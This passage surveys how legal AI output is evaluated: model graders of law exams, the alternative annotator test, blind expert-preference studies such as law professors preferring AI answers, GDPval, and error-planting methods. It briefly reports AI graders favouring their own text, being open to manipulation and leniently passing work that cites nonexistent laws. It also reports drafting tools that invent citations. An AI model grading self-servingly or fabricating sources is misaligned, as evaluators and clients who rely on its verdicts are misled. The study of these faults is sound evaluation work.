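With a task-specific rubric, the model judges one criterion at a time, and a program adds up the points. Nagl recommends using a program for this because models make mistakes in addition.

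His survey includes two studies that show how much a guide can help. Both used GPT-5 to grade students' exam scripts and compared its grades with human ones:

| Scripts | Measure | Without a guide | With a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| German criminal law | Weighted kappa | .31 | .60 |
| German public law | Weighted kappa | .58 | .91 |
| Four US law exams | Correlation | .66 to .80 | .78 to .93 |

The guide was a sample solution plus a grading scheme in Germany and the professor's rubric in the US. The .91 appears to come from only 16 scripts. The same additions made a later model, GPT-5.1, agree less with the human graders. A reference also doesn't guarantee good grading, as the Swiss headnotes showed.

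### The Polish procurement exam

Karp and colleagues gave a grader an unusually complete guide. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, had each written a judgment for the National Appeal Chamber's qualifying exam. GPT-4o then graded the three judgments using eight criteria from the official committee's documents and a 12-point key to the correct analysis. The committee graded them too. In each cell, the committee's points come first and GPT-4o's second:

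| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic and wording of the ruling (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

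The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed all three judgments easily, while the committee failed them all. The committee ranked GPT-4.1's judgment first, and GPT-4o ranked Claude's first. For GPT-4.1's judgment, the two totals differed by 51 points, 50 of which came from the scores for the provisions and the facts. GPT-4o's totals for the three judgments were within 5 points of each other, while the committee's were up to 29 points apart.

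The case turned on an incomplete document in a company's bid. According to the key, the public buyer should have asked the company to complete the document, as Article 107(2) of the procurement law requires, so the company wins its appeal. The committee found serious mistakes in every judgment:

- GPT-4.1's dealt with a problem that the case did not contain and relied on irrelevant rulings.
- Claude's reached a largely correct result through contradictory reasoning, and some of the articles it cited do not exist.
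- Bielik's bore a date before the appeal and confused the rule on completing documents with the question of whether the bid met the requirements.

All three also got the number of adjudicators wrong.

GPT-4o's comments show two kinds of grading error. It noticed that the judgment Bielik wrote relied on the wrong part of Article 107, but it called this central error "a minor discrepancy" and took off two points. It described the provisions in the judgment Claude wrote as correctly referenced, so it missed the invented ones. A program that looks up every cited article would have caught those. Misjudging the severity of an error is harder to fix. The prompt contained the right answer but no rule about which errors should fail a judgment, and Nagl points out that nobody has tested whether such a rule would have helped.

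Blind grading was impossible because the exam questions had to stay secret until the recruitment results were out, so the committee knew that AI had written the texts. Its members said this didn't affect their grading because the texts were so much worse than the candidates', but people often don't notice their own bias. Bias could explain some of the harshness, though citing an article that doesn't exist is an error regardless of who wrote the text. The study also covers only three judgments on one case, and newer models have since replaced the ones that wrote and graded the texts, so it is weak evidence about how current models grade. But it does show that a model can give high marks to an unusable text even with the correct analysis in its prompt.

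### Where graders have done well

In Legal Research Bench, the grader had a much narrower job, which was to decide whether an answer met one criterion at a time. Before using a model for this, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three candidate graders judge the same 341 rubric items, from 45 answers. They treated the attorneys' majority vote as correct:

| Grader | Agreement with majority | Kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
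|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | .715 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4% | .726 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | .708 | 3.2% | 10.3% |

They chose GPT-5.4, even though its kappa was slightly lower than Gemini's, because its two kinds of error, wrong passes and wrong fails, were closer to balance. Balance matters because an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 10% of the items that the attorneys had passed. If those mistakes were spread at random, a perfect answer with nine criteria would pass only 37% of the time. The mistakes seem to have clustered in a few answers, since GPT-5.4's overall verdict matched the attorneys' on 39 of the 45 answers.

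The questions were well suited to a model grader because the attorneys included only those with an answer objective enough for lawyers to agree on, and wrote down everything a correct answer needed. The results are weak evidence of how well the same model would judge strategy or drafting choices.

HealthBench (2025), a test of AI answers to health questions, includes 34 criteria on which physicians had reached a consensus. Nagl reports that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians on these criteria was within the range of the physicians' agreement with each other.

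In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini scored German case solutions on ten general criteria, such as issue spotting and legal grounding, with access to the reference solution. On 30 solutions written by people, half of whom could use AI, its scores correlated at .76 with the average of three blind reviewers. For pass or fail, kappa was .60.

The grader's correlation of .76 with the average of the three reviewers is about what would be expected from a fourth human reviewer. A single reviewer had an ICC of .63, so the average of three has a reliability of about .84 by the Spearman-Brown formula. A fourth reviewer would therefore correlate with that average at roughly √(.63 × .84) = .73.

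The grader did less well on the 15 AI-written solutions, with a correlation of .64 and a kappa of .40. The drop could be chance with so few texts, but it matters because most evaluators want to grade AI-written text. Nagl adds that the grader and the reviewers disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference solution. German law protects candidates who take such a different route.

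### Splitting an answer into claims

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, tried to do without a reference answer. They asked four lawyers how they review an answer about a contract, and the lawyers described checking it claim by claim against the document. The grader copies this. It gets the contract, splits the answer into single claims, labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds anything important that is missing. A program then calculates the scores:

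- correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)
- precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)
- recall = correct / (correct + missing)

In one example, the question is what the payment terms are. The answer contains two correct claims, including that customers have 45 days to pay an invoice, and one irrelevant claim. It leaves out that the supplier may suspend its services if a customer pays late. Correctness is 2/2 = 1, while precision and recall are both 2/3. The relevance score is the F1 of precision and recall, so it is also 2/3 (0.67).

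The scores had these correlations with lawyers' ratings:

| | Company's own contracts | LegalBench contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .26 | .70 |
| Relevance | .37 | .35 |

These figures are better than those for every alternative in the study, but the alternatives were weak: overlap scores, similar automatic scores and an off-the-shelf grading tool with no legal guidance. On relevance, the tool gave nearly every answer close to full marks, so its scores varied too little to correlate much with anything. A grader with a lawyer's rubric would have been much harder to beat.

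The .70 is based on 170 answers, including 20 wrong or partly wrong ones that the researchers wrote themselves because the models had made few mistakes on LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. Deliberate errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones. The grader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current model might do better. Some of the researchers worked for the legal AI company Robin AI.

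### Matching a majority and matching a colleague

Legal Research Bench reports a kappa of .71 to .73 between the model graders and the majority vote of three attorneys, and .64 between one attorney and another. The higher figures don't show that the graders are better than the attorneys, because a majority vote removes many individual mistakes and is therefore easier to match.

If each lawyer is right on about 80% of yes-or-no items and their mistakes are independent, two lawyers agree on 68% of the items. The majority of three lawyers is right on 90%. A language model grader that is also right on 80%, with independent mistakes, agrees with that majority on 74%. Its agreement rate is six points higher than the rate between two lawyers, even though it is only as accurate as each of them.

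The published figures allow a rough correction. The attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4% of the items. (The study's table describes the figure this way, while its text describes it as agreement with the majority.) With three voters and two possible verdicts, each item is either unanimous or a two-to-one split. In a split, only one of the three pairs agrees. If u is the share of unanimous items, then:

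u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.834, so u ≈ 0.75

On average, an attorney is in the majority on all the unanimous items and two thirds of the others, or 92% of the time overall, compared with 87.4% for the grader. This comparison favors the attorneys, though, because each attorney's own vote counts toward the majority.

The fairest comparison would be between the grader and one attorney at a time. From the published figures, the grader's average agreement with a single attorney could be between 79% and 87.5%, depending on whether its mistakes fell on the unanimous items or the split ones. The grader could therefore be a little worse or a little better than an attorney, so the study supports calling it roughly comparable but not superior.

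Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, warn that comparing a model grader with an average of human scores makes the grader look better than it is. They therefore compare both the grader and a human whose scores are not in the average against that same average.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a formal test. An evaluator checks whether the model is closer to the rest of a panel than one of the panel's own members is. The test has six steps:

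1. At least three experts and the model grade the same answers, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The evaluator leaves out one expert and measures how close the model's grade for each answer is to the remaining experts' grades. For points, the distance is the root of the mean squared difference. For verdicts such as pass or fail, closeness is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same verdict.
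3. The evaluator does the same for the expert who was left out.
4. The evaluator calculates two shares. ρ(model) is the share of answers on which the model is at least as close as the expert, and ρ(expert) is the share on which the expert is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
5. A paired t-test shows whether ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(expert) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the time and money that the model saves.
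6. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 5 for every expert, corrects for running several tests and counts how many experts the model has beaten. It passes if it beats at least half of them.

For example, if lawyers A, B and C score a memo 4, 6 and 7, and the model scores it 6, then the model's distance from B and C is √((0² + 1²)/2) = 0.71 and A's is √((2² + 3²)/2) = 2.55, so the model is closer on this memo. If the model is closer on 45 of 100 memos, A is closer on 30 and they tie on 25, then ρ(model) is 0.70 and ρ(expert) is 0.55, because ties count for both. With an allowance of 0.15, the model clearly beats A.

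The allowance lets a model pass even if it loses to an expert more often than it wins. If A were closer on 40% of the memos and the model on 35%, the model would trail by 0.05, which is less than the allowance of 0.15, and with 500 memos it would count as beating A. An evaluator who needs a grader at least as good as a lawyer should set ε to zero. Calderon and colleagues also suggest requiring the model to beat more than half of the experts when the stakes are high.

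The standard test measures how closely an expert agrees with the others, so experts with a minority view do badly. On the contested Thai bar essays, most models would beat the strict examiner just by agreeing with the other two. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant that takes more account of minority opinions.

Rare cardinal errors also have little effect on the test's result. If three of 100 memos contain a cardinal error and the model misses all three, its share of wins changes by at most 0.03. A firm that worries about cardinal errors should therefore test for them separately, on memos chosen because they contain such errors.

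Several model graders of legal text have passed the test. *LEXam* (2025) applied it to 50 Swiss law exam answers, with three experts. The best method, which beat all three experts, was to have several inexpensive models grade each answer and keep the lowest score. This probably works because models tend to grade too generously, as GPT-4o did in the Polish study. In BenGER, two graders from different companies passed the test when grading the human-written solutions.

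The original test requires all panel members to grade the same answers, which is hard to arrange with busy lawyers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. A program repeatedly draws a few human grades for each answer, replaces one with the model's grade and checks whether the mixed panel agrees about as well as the all-human one. The test often needs only about 100 answers. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task. A pass on contract questions is therefore little reason to trust the same model on court judgments.

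### Questions that the grader cannot answer

Without a guide, a language model's grades depend on its own recall of the law. If the law gives a creditor six years to sue but the model applies a limit of three, it will mark a memo that says six years wrong and one that says three years right, and its explanation will sound equally convincing in both cases.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) found, according to Enguehard and colleagues' summary, that language models grade much worse without good reference answers, especially on questions they can't answer correctly themselves. Nagl makes the stronger claim that models without such references agree with experts only on questions they can answer. Newer models can answer more questions, which should make them better graders. But the models being graded improve too, so the mistakes that remain may be ones that both models make. An expert's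 reference answer helps most in those cases.

Adding more graders doesn't solve this if they have learned the same wrong rule. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested graders that judge how well AI agents use software tools. The graders agreed with each other on 92.6% of verdicts without a reference answer and on 79.1% with one. The study attributes the higher agreement without a reference to the prompt, which led the graders to use a narrower range of verdicts. The lower agreement with a reference therefore doesn't show that the reference made the grading worse.

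Mukherjee and colleagues compared 42 language-model graders with people on two sets of texts in eight languages used in India. On subjective qualities, the graders agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% as high as people's agreement with each other. The gap mostly closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Combining the graders' judgments moved the result closer to the graders' shared view rather than the human one.

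Panels of models can still help with random errors, although an evaluator can't treat the models' agreement as proof that they are right. *GPBam* cites a study of German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised the weighted kappa with the experts' grades by up to 0.15 over the best single model, provided the models had the full grading material.

### Biases of model graders

Like human reviewers, model graders tend to favour longer answers, and in side-by-side comparisons their choice can depend on which answer comes first. Evaluators can randomise the order, as they do for people, or run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. Changing the wording of the prompt can also change the scores.

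Other biases are specific to models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that graders recognise and prefer their own text. Later work linked this preference to how familiar a text is to the model, so using a different model as the grader may not remove it completely. Enguehard and colleagues used two closely related models, with one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the answers and the next version grading them.

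Agreement rates alone can't show whether a grader favours models from its own company. In Legal Research Bench, each grader agreed least with the attorneys when it judged models from its own company. Drozdov and colleagues take this as evidence that the graders were not lenient towards those models, but leniency would also lower agreement, because a lenient grader would pass answers that the attorneys failed. Settling the question would require knowing whether the extra disagreements were mostly wrong passes or wrong fails.

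A model can also give the same answer different grades on different runs. Namazov and colleagues compared several open models with a legal expert who had judged 30 sets of extracted passages. Most of the models reached only fair agreement with the expert, with kappas between 0.2 and 0.4, and the sample was too small to make even that result reliable. Consistent grades would also have been weak evidence of accuracy. DeShong and colleagues mention two small graders whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of people. Graders can also be manipulated, so an evaluator should be more careful when a writer knows that a model will grade the text and gains from a high score.

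An easy way to find serious faults in a grader is to give it answers whose correct scores are already known. *GPBam* includes three for every case: the reference solution, the reference solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The first should get close to full marks and the other two almost none. The solution to another case is the most revealing because it is expert legal writing about the wrong problem, so a grader that rewards it is responding to style.

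Nagl suggests testing graders with subtler variations of a real answer. Padding should not raise the score, a paraphrase should not change it, and removing the decisive reason should lower it. A well-argued alternative solution should not lose points. According to his survey, nobody has yet tested a grader of legal answers on alternative solutions or follow-on errors in this way.

### Which cases go to a person

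A good but imperfect grader can handle the easy cases and leave the rest to lawyers. Enguehard and colleagues tried this with fixed thresholds, exempting an answer from further review if its correctness score was 1 and its relevance score was at least 0.80, or 0.85 for the public contracts. This saved up to 50% of the review time on the company's own contracts and up to 30% on the public ones. To decide whether the time saved is worthwhile, a firm also needs to know how many faulty answers were exempted from review.

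Many systems would use the grader's confidence to decide which cases experts review. The model can state its confidence, or the evaluator can estimate it from how much the grade varies between runs. Suppose a firm has 1,000 memos, and the grader is confident about 800 of them and right about 96% of those. If the lawyers read only the other 200, they won't see the 32 memos that the grader confidently misjudged.

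These mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. A grader that has no information about a recent change in the law will misjudge every memo that applies the old rule with high confidence, and repeated runs will give the same wrong verdict. Nagl notes that sorting by confidence can keep average agreement with human graders at a chosen level, but only for texts like those used to set it up, and without guaranteeing agreement on any particular text.

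He therefore proposes sending certain cases to a person however confident the model is:

- answers that take a route the rubric does not foresee
- answers that contradict themselves
- answers to which the grader could not apply a criterion
- answers for which the grader quoted a passage that a program can't find in the text
- grades close to the pass mark

The results of the Polish exam suggest that lawyers should review any answer with a possible cardinal error, whatever its total score. GPT-4o's comment on Article 107 would have alerted a procurement lawyer, but a system that checked only the score of 85 points would have accepted the judgment. Lawyers should also read a random sample of the answers the grader cleared, without seeing its scores, because this is the only way to find faults that none of the rules anticipate. The firm has to repeat the check after every model update, because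 in one study that Nagl cites, updates changed a grader's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

All of this reduces the savings. In a calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items for the combined result to be as accurate as human grading. The savings are greatest when a developer wants to compare many versions of a tool and can tolerate some wrong verdicts. In a German law exam, the examiner must personally read every script, so none can be left to the model. The same should apply to a memo that a client will rely on, which a lawyer has to read anyway. Once she has formed a view, she can use the grader's list of possible errors to check her own review.

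## When experts prefer the AI's answer

In blind comparisons, experts now often prefer AI-written text to human work. For example, in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contracts professors from 14 US law schools preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers about 75% of the time.

### Sixteen professors and 40 questions

The professors all teach first-year contracts from the same casebook. Each submitted eight questions of the kind that students ask after class, and the researchers picked 40, ten of each type:

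- Recall of a case or statute, such as the facts of a well-known roofing dispute.
- Recall of doctrine, such as whether a counteroffer ends the original offer.
- Hypotheticals. In one, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then revokes the promise through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there.
- Policy, such as why contract law disfavours punitive damages.

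Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues. The professors were asked to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and, if possible, to do no research. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. NotebookLM largely runs on the same model but could also draw on the casebook. Both systems were prompted to write about 90 words per answer, the average length of sample answers the professors had supplied earlier.

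Finally, the professors compared 2,918 pairs of answers. For each pair, they had to choose the answer they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed. Each pair contained either a professor's answer and an AI system's answer, or one answer from each of the two AI systems. No professor judged their own work. The professors could also flag any answer they thought would harm a student's learning. In trial runs, each choice took about 45 seconds.

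| | Wins when AI faced a professor | Average share of judges who flagged an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 3.4% |
| NotebookLM | 74.8% | 3.6% |
| Professors, average | 24.7% | 12.1% |
| Professors, lowest to highest | 3.0% to 51.2% | 1.0% to 39.8% |

Every professor chose the AI answers at least 56% of the time. The AI systems' lead was about the same for all four types of question. Access to the casebook didn't seem to help NotebookLM, which lost about 60% of its comparisons with Gemini.

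The pooled flag rate for the two AI systems, 3.5%, is the average share of judges who flagged each answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. Suppose ten professors read each of 100 answers. A rate of 3.5% could mean that all ten flagged three or four answers, or that 35 answers received one flag each. If all those single flags were correct, about a third of the answers would be faulty. The professors' 12% has the same ambiguity, so the comparison still favours the AI systems.

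Both systems date from 2025. To cover later ones, the researchers used Llama-4 Maverick as a grader, after finding that it agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did. It judged another 42,652 pairs and ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and the professors last. This is weaker evidence because the researchers validated the grader against quick human preferences, so it may miss the same things people miss when they judge quickly.

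### From "preferred" to "better"

Stanford Law School announced the results under a headline saying that AI outperforms law professors. To get from the professors' choices to a general claim about legal work, one needs an argument like this:

1. In blind comparisons, law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers.
2. Experts prefer answers that are more correct and better reasoned.
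3. They notice the errors in what they read.
4. The professors' answers were the best that professors can do.
5. Short answers to students' questions are representative of legal work.
6. Therefore, AI does legal work better than law professors.

The study supports the first premise well. Salinas and colleagues limit their claims to short answers like those professors give in office hours. They don't draw the general conclusion, but readers of the headline may well draw it, so the other premises are worth testing.

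The professors' preferences don't show which answers were correct, because nobody graded correctness separately. The professors weighed accuracy together with clarity and usefulness for teaching, so an answer could win because it was easier to follow. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, says in Stanford Law School's podcast interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that the AI answers were often more complete. They covered exceptions and unusual cases, while the professors tended to go straight to the point. Covering more exceptions is an advantage if they are right, but each one is another chance to make a mistake. A separate accuracy check would have been fairly easy, because the professors had labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer.

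The researchers have two replies. The first is that style doesn't fully explain the result. They measured seven features of each answer, including length, readability and confident tone, and used them to predict which answer would win. Longer answers won more often, despite the limits in the prompts, but the AI answers won more often than the features predicted. The researchers infer that content explains part of this remaining advantage. That seems likely, although a program that counts words and question marks can't measure every kind of polish. An unusually apt example would also count as unexplained "content", even if the law in it was wrong.

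The other reply is that the professors applied a shared professional standard. When several of them judged the same pair, they agreed about 65% to 77% of the time, depending on the type of question. The researchers compare this with the lowest agreement possible given how many judges chose the AI answer. If a share p of the judges chose it, they put this minimum at:

|1 − 2p|

With Gemini's win rate of 76%, the minimum possible agreement between judges is 52%. Exceeding that minimum is very weak evidence of a shared standard, because under the researchers' formulas agreement can never fall below it, even if every judge chooses at random. Two judges who each picked the AI answer at random 76% of the time would agree on about 64% of pairs (0.76² + 0.24²). Agreement was 77% on policy questions, well above that level, but roughly 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals, barely above it. The researchers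 say that a further analysis, based on correlations, also supports a shared standard. The agreement figures alone make a good case for a shared standard on policy questions but a weak case on hypotheticals, which are closest to legal reasoning in practice.

The judges had no time to look up possible errors, though that may not matter much for this material. At 250 words a minute, reading two 90-word answers takes 43 of the 45 seconds. The judges saw all the pairs for one question together, so they would have recognised some answers and read faster, but not by enough to check anything. The participants appear to be the paper's 16 co-authors from outside Stanford, who include the casebook's three authors. People with that expertise should spot a misstated rule about counteroffers from memory.

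The researchers also checked whether the strongest professors were harder to impress, and found no clear sign of it. But they measured a professor's strength by how often colleagues preferred the professor's own quick answers, so the check can't reveal a kind of mistake that all 16 tend to overlook.

The professors' answers were not meant to be their best. A professor with an hour and a library would presumably do better than one with three minutes. The professors marked 14 of their 153 answers as outside their course or as needing research, and leaving those out barely changed the results, but the rest were still quick answers. Individual professors won from 3% to 51% of their comparisons, and some of that spread may reflect how much effort they made.

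The comparison is fair for a student with a quick question, since a busy professor is the realistic alternative. Salinas and colleagues add that the AI systems ran on default settings with a short prompt, so their answers weren't the best they could produce either.

The weakest premise is that short answers represent legal work. The questions come from one first-year course, and the casebook contained enough to answer 29 of the 40. Only seven depended on a vague standard and three on a lack of clear rules. None involved a client's file, a deadline or a judge who might disagree.

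Results from other subjects are less favourable to AI. A study by Lisa Larrimore Ouellette and colleagues, presented in TaxProf Blog's *Can AI Hold Office Hours?*, also examined using AI to answer students' questions, with a focus on accuracy. Nyarko says the models did less well in that study, which covered intellectual property, though its design also differed. Salinas and colleagues point out that earlier studies of legal tasks mostly used models without the step-by-step reasoning of newer ones.

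The results support only the conclusion that contracts professors who rely on memory would usually rather give a first-year student the AI's short answer than a colleague's hurried one. This is useful to anyone who runs a law course, but Salinas and colleagues did not measure whether students would learn more, and they recommend trials that do.

### Finished work from 44 occupations

OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives the human side a better chance. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. They require finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human expert, and ranks them, which gives the model a win, a tie or a loss.

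The newest results against human work come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published in April 2026:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with the lower figure of 75% in the professors study, because GDPval counts ties in the model's favour, while the professors had to choose. If a fifth of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, counting only half of them for the model would lower its figure to about 75%.

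GDPval makes it much harder to argue that the professionals weren't trying, and its tasks resemble paid work more than writing a 90-word answer does. But it still measures preference, and experts can prefer work for different reasons. In earlier GDPval results, Claude did especially well on visual quality, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and calculations. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. In the 15% of comparisons that GPT-5.5 lost, its work may have had clumsy formatting or a mistake that would lose a client's case.

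OpenAI acknowledges that the model gets only one attempt at each task, so the test doesn't cover work that takes several drafts or requires building up context. Lawyers often have to find out what the client wants before they have a well-defined task. OpenAI also sells some of the models it tests.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, an independent version of the test, covers more recent models. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. On the usual scale for such ratings, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and the margins of error are around 25 points. The ratings compare AI models only with each other, so they don't show how far any model is ahead of or behind professionals.

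### Grading work done with and without AI

A randomised trial can test how AI affects legal work without asking experts which text they prefer. Researchers randomly assign people to do legal tasks with or without AI, then have graders score the results. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial, which used law students. Access to GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

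In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with two newer tools. Upper-level law students worked without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%.

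Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes an earlier version of the study with 127 students. Graders found that Vincent AI made the work clearer, better organised and more professional. Accuracy hardly improved in any assignment, and in one it got worse. A reader asked only to choose between two memos might have picked the clearer one, and the results would not have shown the loss of accuracy.

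The graders also found three cases of invented material in the work done with Vincent AI, 11 with o1-preview and four without AI. These numbers are too small to rank the tools with confidence. If the students did equal amounts of work with o1-preview and without AI, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

This design is the closest of the three to how lawyers use AI, because it tests a person working with the tool. Its weaknesses are that the participants were students and the tools date from 2024. The accuracy scores also depend on how well the graders found mistakes, a problem all three designs share.

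### Faults that reviewers no longer see

Nyarko describes running into this problem himself when he had Claude Opus draft a company's charter from a term sheet, a short summary of what investors and founders have agreed. Nyarko, who teaches contracts, thought the draft looked fine, but a colleague who specialises in venture financing told him it was basically trash. When the researchers later gave the model standard industry templates and spent about a week on the process, experts in the field generally considered the results very good. Nyarko stresses that this was anecdotal.

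A more specialised reviewer solved the problem of the bad charter. But once a model writes as well as the best specialists, there may be nobody who can reliably find the remaining flaws in its work.

Even before then, progress makes the remaining errors harder to count. Suppose a firm's old tool makes 40 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones per 100 memos, and its lawyers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. The new tool makes just two obvious errors but as many subtle ones as before:

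| Per 100 memos | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| New tool | 12 | 3.8 | 8.2 |

The new tool is better and safer for clients. The lawyers now report a tenth as many errors as before, but the number of errors that reach clients has fallen by only about a third, so a firm that relies on its lawyers' reports will greatly overestimate the improvement. The lawyers' catch rate has dropped from 76% to 32%, even though none of them has become less careful.

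Experts may also become less careful, or find the text harder to judge. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers often struggle to understand AI answers to complex or unfamiliar questions well enough to evaluate them. They think junior lawyers have the most trouble. The essay uses this argument to explain why legal practice has changed so little, and does not measure how many errors lawyers miss.

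There is also some evidence that working with AI can help. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a newer trial in which about 100 law students synthesised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early on did better later, even after the researchers took it away. However, doing better on one's own memo is a different skill from finding faults in someone else's.

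### Planting errors

An evaluator can directly measure what reviewers miss by inserting known mistakes into some of the texts, without revealing where, and counting how many the reviewers report.

The catch rate for planted errors also gives an estimate of how many real errors the lawyers missed. Suppose 40 memos each contain one planted error. The lawyers find 24 of these, or 60%, and also report 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the memos contain about 20 real errors (12 / 0.60), and the lawyers missed about eight.

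The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If the lawyers catch only 30% of real errors, there were about 40, and 28 are still in the memos. Planted errors are probably often easier to spot than real ones, since somebody had to think of them. A firm can make the test harder by planting copies of mistakes that were found only after a memo had gone to a client.

The same method can test whether AI help makes reviewers better. The evaluator randomly gives half of them a list of possible errors from an AI system, then compares the two groups' catch rates and false alarms. The planted errors should include some that the system misses, because reviewers with a list may stop looking for anything that isn't on it.

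*Lacey* was an accidental test of this kind. The lawyers at both firms missed every wrong citation, but they hadn't checked any, so the case is better evidence of their habits than of what they could have caught.

Salinas and colleagues did not plant any errors in the AI answers, although their design would have made it easy. They could have reversed a rule in each of 20 answers, for example by stating that a counteroffer leaves the original offer open. The original 75% preference rate would be very weak evidence of correctness if the professors had still preferred the altered answers 70% of the time, but a drop to 10% would have made the study much stronger evidence that the AI answers were right.

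### Checking a source and judging an argument

Reviewers can still make some checks even when the AI writes better than they do. An example in *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025), a study of older legal research tools, shows which checks they can and can't make. A tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules for the claim that certain deadlines are jurisdictional, which roughly means that a court can't excuse a party who misses them.

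There is no such paragraph. Anyone with a copy of the rules, even a trainee who has never handled a bankruptcy, can find that out in a minute.

The claim is probably wrong as well. In *Kontrick v. Ryan*, the US Supreme Court held in 2004 that deadlines under a related provision are not jurisdictional. To challenge the tool's answer on this basis, a reviewer has to know or find the case and judge whether its reasoning applies to a different provision. A reviewer who only checks sources would delete the false citation but might leave the false claim, which would then be harder to notice.

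Evaluators can make source checks a condition for passing. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a legal test by Harvey, using 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. It compares every document with the task's source material. Work that meets every rubric criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination.

An argument is harder to check piece by piece, because a memo can quote five real cases accurately and still omit the one that decides the dispute. Checking the citations won't reveal the omission. The reviewer can ask the AI for the best authority against its own conclusion and then read that authority. If the AI doesn't produce the missing case, she has to find it herself. Either way, she still has to decide whether the case applies to her client.

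## What a sample of expert reviews can prove

Reviewers can read only some of the answers a tool will ever write, even if they miss no errors in those they read. Suppose housing lawyers review 100 pieces of advice that an AI tool has drafted for tenants and find no serious error. The charity that runs the tool can't yet conclude that the tool is fit to advise tenants. Under Kane's steps from a test score to a decision, the charity must also show that 100 answers are enough, that the lawyers missed no serious errors, that tenants will get similar answers and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

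### No errors in 100 answers

If a tool makes a serious error in a share p of its answers, a random sample of n answers contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out only those rates that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If experts find no errors in a random sample of n answers, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at about 3/n. For 100 clean answers, the limit is about 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication.

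| Clean reviews | Highest rate not ruled out | Hours at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 4 |
| 100 | 3% | 33 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 333 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

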